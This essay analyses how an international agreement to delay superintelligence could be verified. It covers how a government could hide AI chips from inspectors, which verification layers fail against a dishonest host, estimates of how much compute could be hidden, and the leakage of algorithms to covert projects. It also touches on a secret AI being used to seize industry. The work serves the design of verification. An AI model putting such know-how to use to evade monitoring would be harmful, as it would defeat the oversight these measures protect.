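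If a Chinese developer rents a large cluster in Malaysia, for example, Malaysian authorities can obtain the meter readings, and the US government may have a licence application that names the customer. The Chinese government has neither record, and although Chinese law lets it demand data that its companies store abroad, it first has to know that the data exists. Until then, the US government could know more about the cluster than the Chinese government does.

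## How much computing could a state hide under an inspected agreement?

In the Malaysian example, two governments would hold records of the rented cluster, and neither would have to show them to China. An international agreement with inspections could require them to do so. Each country's regulator would then become one of its rivals' main sources of information, so hiding AI development from the regulator and hiding it from a foreign government would partly become the same problem.

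A country's own regulator can help rival states detect cheating by a company. Chinese officials cannot enter a building in Texas or read its electricity meter, but American officials can, and under an agreement they would pass on what they found. When the government itself is cheating, its regulator can pass on false records instead, and rivals who trust those records may stop looking for violations.

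Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a hidden project exists, and that it is equally likely to belong to a company or to the state. Suppose also that the regulator would find and report a company's project 80% of the time but would never report the state's. If the regulator reports that it found nothing, the rival should lower its estimate only to about 6%. A rival that assumed the regulator would report state projects as reliably as company ones would lower it to about 2%.

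*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a draft treaty under which countries would gather their AI chips into monitored data centres. It expects countries to locate the large existing sites within days or weeks, but says this may not give enough assurance if a country deliberately undermines its own effort to gather the chips.

### Six layers and a dishonest host

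Baker and colleagues designed their six layers of verification to work even against states determined to hide violations, as long as the violation involves thousands of AI chips running for months. The last column of this table gives a rough judgement of how well each layer would work if the host government were dishonest.

| Layer | How it works | If the host government cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips keep records of their work for confidential analysis | Survives at declared sites only if rivals can trust the chips, which is hard when the host makes them |
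| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips | Survives at declared sites if the devices resist tampering |
| Power meters and other sensors | Trusted computers rerun samples of the declared work, and sensors show whether the total adds up | Survives at declared sites if the sensors resist tampering |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Weakened, because the host can threaten staff and their families |
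| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Weakened, because the host can prepare or intimidate witnesses |
| National intelligence | Rivals use their own spies and intercepted messages | Survives, because it needs no help from the host |

Baker and colleagues think that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own. The three technical layers could do so only if inspectors knew where the chips were. A sensor measures only the data centre it is attached to, so it can't reveal chips that never reached a declared site. To find those, inspectors would need to know how many chips the factories made and where each one went.

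Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the part of enforcement most likely to become impossible as the permitted amount of computing falls. Most unconcealed sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents remain detectable, but inspectors cannot rule out hidden sites of up to 100,000. Koopmanschap and Barten still don't recommend putting most research into detection, because work on monitoring known chips may progress faster.

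National intelligence is therefore the only layer of verification that still largely works at an undeclared site when the host state is dishonest, though other governments may not trust a rival's secret evidence.

### The Plan A estimate

The most specific public estimate of what a state could hide comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. Its *AI 2040* (2026) recommends, but does not predict, a deal between the United States and China, called Plan A, that would delay superintelligence until 2040.

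Under the plan, each country would regulate its own companies and the others would check the results. Rodriguez and Cox report in their summary of the plan that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

The plan's supplement on covert projects considers a Chinese effort to divert chips that begins one year before the deal, assuming that China runs the diversion well and that the United States competently carries out the plan's recommended policies. It estimates with 80% confidence that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

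That figure estimates what China might have when the deal begins. It does not account for the chance that someone later exposes the project, which is a separate step. The group also uses its model of AI progress to estimate how quickly a hidden project could advance with a given number of chips. Its members had different intuitions about covert projects and describe their remaining uncertainty as substantial.

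By today's standards, 1.5 million H100-equivalents is a very large amount of computing to hide. It equals Colossus 2 and is more than twice Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. It would fill 15 sites of the largest size that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out.

But the scenario is set in a world with about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, roughly ten times as many as companies had sold by March 2026. The top of the range, 1.4%, would be 2.8 million H100-equivalents in that world but only about 280,000 in March 2026. If chip production grows more slowly than in the scenario, the same percentages would represent much smaller hidden projects.

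A state could also divide its chips among many sites. Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000, each using about 6 megawatts. But 500,000 H100s would fill 100 such clusters. If each cluster had an independent 1% chance of being discovered in a year, rivals would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that year.

It is much less plausible that a state could hide AI training on ordinary phones and computers, because no government could secretly use as many as it would need. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

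### Half a million chips among 200 million

In one branch of the scenario, a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents hidden under a hydroelectric dam. At the speeds assumed earlier, it could repeat a training run of Grok 4's size in about 18 days. But it would have only 0.25% of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents. About half of that total goes to AI research and development, so declared researchers would have 200 times as much computing power as the hidden ones.

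A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why a covert project seems to need until about 2044 to build superintelligence, when an open race would have produced it in 2031. The reader estimated that the deal would begin only about a year before 2031, and argued that the hidden researchers could read everything declared researchers published. The group replied that computing power is a key driver of progress and that a covert project would have much less of it.

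The reply is reasonable, but comparing the hidden project with the rest of the world makes inspections look somewhat more effective than they would be, because declared developers would duplicate much of each other's work. If the largest declared developer had a tenth of all research computing, or 10 million H100-equivalents, it would have 20 times as much as the hidden project, compared with 200 times for the rest of the world combined.

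A project with only a small share of computing also takes longer, which gives rivals more time to find it. At the 24% yearly chance of exposure implied by the three nuclear sites in the earlier table, a project that ran from 2030 to 2044 would have a 98% chance of exposure. The true figure is probably lower, since the Soviet and Iranian programmes went unconfirmed for 15 and 18 years. Even so, a hidden project that needs 14 years is much more likely to be exposed than one that needs three months.

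### Leaked algorithms

The hidden project would need less time if it had better algorithms. Plan A would require companies to publish their research, partly so that no company or government could keep a dangerous advance to itself, but a covert project could also read those publications.

Suppose someone publishes a training method that achieves the same results with a tenth of the computation. If everyone adopts it, the hidden project still has 0.25% of the world's capacity, but it needs only a tenth as much computing to reach a given level of ability. If regulators ban the method as unsafe and declared developers obey, but the hidden project uses it, its 500,000 chips can do what would take declared developers 5 million, and its effective share rises to about 2.5%. A hundredfold improvement would raise that share to about 20%.

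The AI Futures Project proposes letting AI advance mainly through more chips, which a covert project cannot copy, while regulators slow algorithmic research. They would also steer companies towards improvements that are hard to pass on, such as methods that work only at very large scale or on particular hardware. A member of the group conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, because compulsory publication might not discourage research enough.

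A covert project would still have to test its ideas in large experiments, but a state with 500,000 chips could do this much more easily than a university group with eight.

The world's total computing power matters less if AI becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability. On one rough estimate, a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. If algorithms ever became as efficient as the brain, the median hidden stock could run about 1.5 million human-level minds, however many chips other countries had. Nobody knows how to write such algorithms, but negotiators have to consider them if an agreement is meant to last until 2040.

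### Would it be safer to dismantle the chip industry?

One critic, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, would go further than Plan A and destroy many existing AI chips and the factories and machines that make them. Governments can count and control these more easily than they can control ideas. The critic thinks that if the agreement later collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again.

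The critic also worries less about covert projects, because espionage would be more than 70% likely to expose one and governments that had just destroyed their own chip industries would probably bomb it. Most hidden chips might also wear out after about five years of use, with no factory to replace them. The 70% is a personal judgement, but the argument about wear is useful. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year, a hidden stock of 500,000 would shrink to about 160,000 in five years.

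The group considers dismantling a serious alternative, but points out that it would make hidden chips more valuable. A country with 100,000 secret chips would gain little advantage under Plan A, where the declared data centres are huge, but might be far ahead in a world that had given up advanced computing. The group imagines negotiations still dragging on in 2040 while a covert project, after years of improvements in algorithms, is close to automating AI research.

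The critic replies that a smarter AI would still need factories and robots before it could give its owner much power, and rivals would notice the construction. Under Plan A those factories and robots would already exist, and whoever controlled the secret AI might use it to seize them. The group doesn't think the answer is obvious. Much depends on what the hidden AI could do without new industry. The critic's case is weaker if the AI could carry out cyberattacks, which need no robots.

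### Looking for covert projects

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists eight measures against covert projects, roughly in order of priority:

1. protected channels for whistleblowers
2. spying on organisations already thought likely to cheat
3. spying to discover unknown ones
4. interviews with researchers and officials
5. international search warrants
6. public declarations by leaders that taking part is a serious offence
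7. lie detection
8. sting operations

For whistleblowers, it proposes money, anonymity and asylum that covers their families. It models the payments on the American financial regulator's reward programme, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The offer of asylum addresses the main way a dishonest government could silence whistleblowers. They would still have to get out of the country, or trust that nobody would identify them before their families had left.

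The paper estimates that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier development, a fairly small number to watch. It speculates that criminalizing the research would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but that estimate would not apply to researchers whose own government told them to continue. Automation could also make watching researchers less useful, because a state that can run copies of an AI researcher needs to recruit fewer humans.

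International warrants would address the problem of a regulator protecting its own government. A judge accepted in advance by the host country could authorise a search of buildings, files and computers. Researchers usually record their ideas and experiments, so a search might find evidence even if the chips had been removed.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent by letting any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, which that member has no right to refuse. No country has ever used this power. A government that demanded an inspection and found nothing would embarrass itself and reveal something about its sources, so a legal right to search may be less useful than it seems.

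Arms-control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 allowed each side to watch the other with its own satellites and sensors, and forbade interference with them. A similar clause in an AI agreement would make some kinds of concealment a violation, even if nobody could prove what the concealed building contained.

Lie detection is the least certain of these measures. American intelligence agencies use polygraphs to screen their staff, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable. The AI Futures Project still relies partly on future lie detectors for its confidence that no covert project would remain by 2040 in the scenario. One member puts the chance of inventing such detectors at about two-thirds if AI stops at the level of top human experts. The group thinks rivals would very likely find a project of 500,000 chips even without lie detectors.

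### Who decides what the evidence means?

The Plan A estimate counts chips that China could divert without leaving *unambiguous* evidence. American officials might still have plenty of ambiguous evidence, such as a gap in a supplier's accounts, an unexplained power line or an engineer who had stopped publishing. Someone would have to decide whether this was enough to conclude that a covert project existed, knowing that a false accusation could wreck the agreement.

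That decision would have very high stakes under Plan A, which would place each side's newest data centres where the other could destroy them, on the theory that neither would then cheat openly. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan includes little about how governments would settle disputes before reaching that point. In one episode of the scenario, the American and Chinese presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other over a new training method until they agree to ban it.

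The essay contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which radar can detect a missile launch and each side knows that the other would see one. A dangerous advance in AI would give no such signal, so governments would depend on experts who often disagree. A leader might also destroy the other side's computers for an unrelated reason, for example because that side's economy depended on them more.

A member of the AI Futures Project replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation, and invited critics to propose better rules. That is a fair defence of the plan as a starting point. But a government deciding whether to sign would want to know what happens if its inspectors report a discrepancy of 200,000 chips, and the plan doesn't cover this.

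The terms of the deal are another obstacle, one that better sensors would not remove. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would attract China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

### Seven inspections or three

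Governments faced a similar choice in 1963 about how much doubt to accept. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests since 1958. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish small ones from earthquakes, so the Western governments wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious tremors.

The Americans had once asked for about 20 inspections a year but had come down to seven by early 1963. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. He said that his own scientists considered inspections unnecessary, and that he was offering them because President Kennedy needed some to win the Senate's approval. Soviet officials also feared that inspectors would spy.

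Neither seven inspections a year nor three would have been certain to catch a secret test. Suppose that 50 unexplained tremors occurred in a year, that five of them were secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random. Seven inspections would have had a 55% chance of reaching at least one of the tests, and three would have had a 28% chance. Better seismometers could have raised both figures by leaving fewer tremors unexplained. But calculation could not settle how much risk of cheating the Senate should accept, or how much risk of spying Moscow should accept.

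The two sides never agreed on a number. In August 1963 they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's tests from outside its borders. The treaty included no on-site inspections and left underground testing legal, and both countries kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

Plan A would leave its signatories with a comparable choice. An 80% range normally leaves a 10% chance that the true figure is above the top of the range, so China might have hidden more than 1.4% of the world's AI computing. An American president who expected an uncontrolled race to end in disaster might accept that risk, while one who expected to win the race might not.
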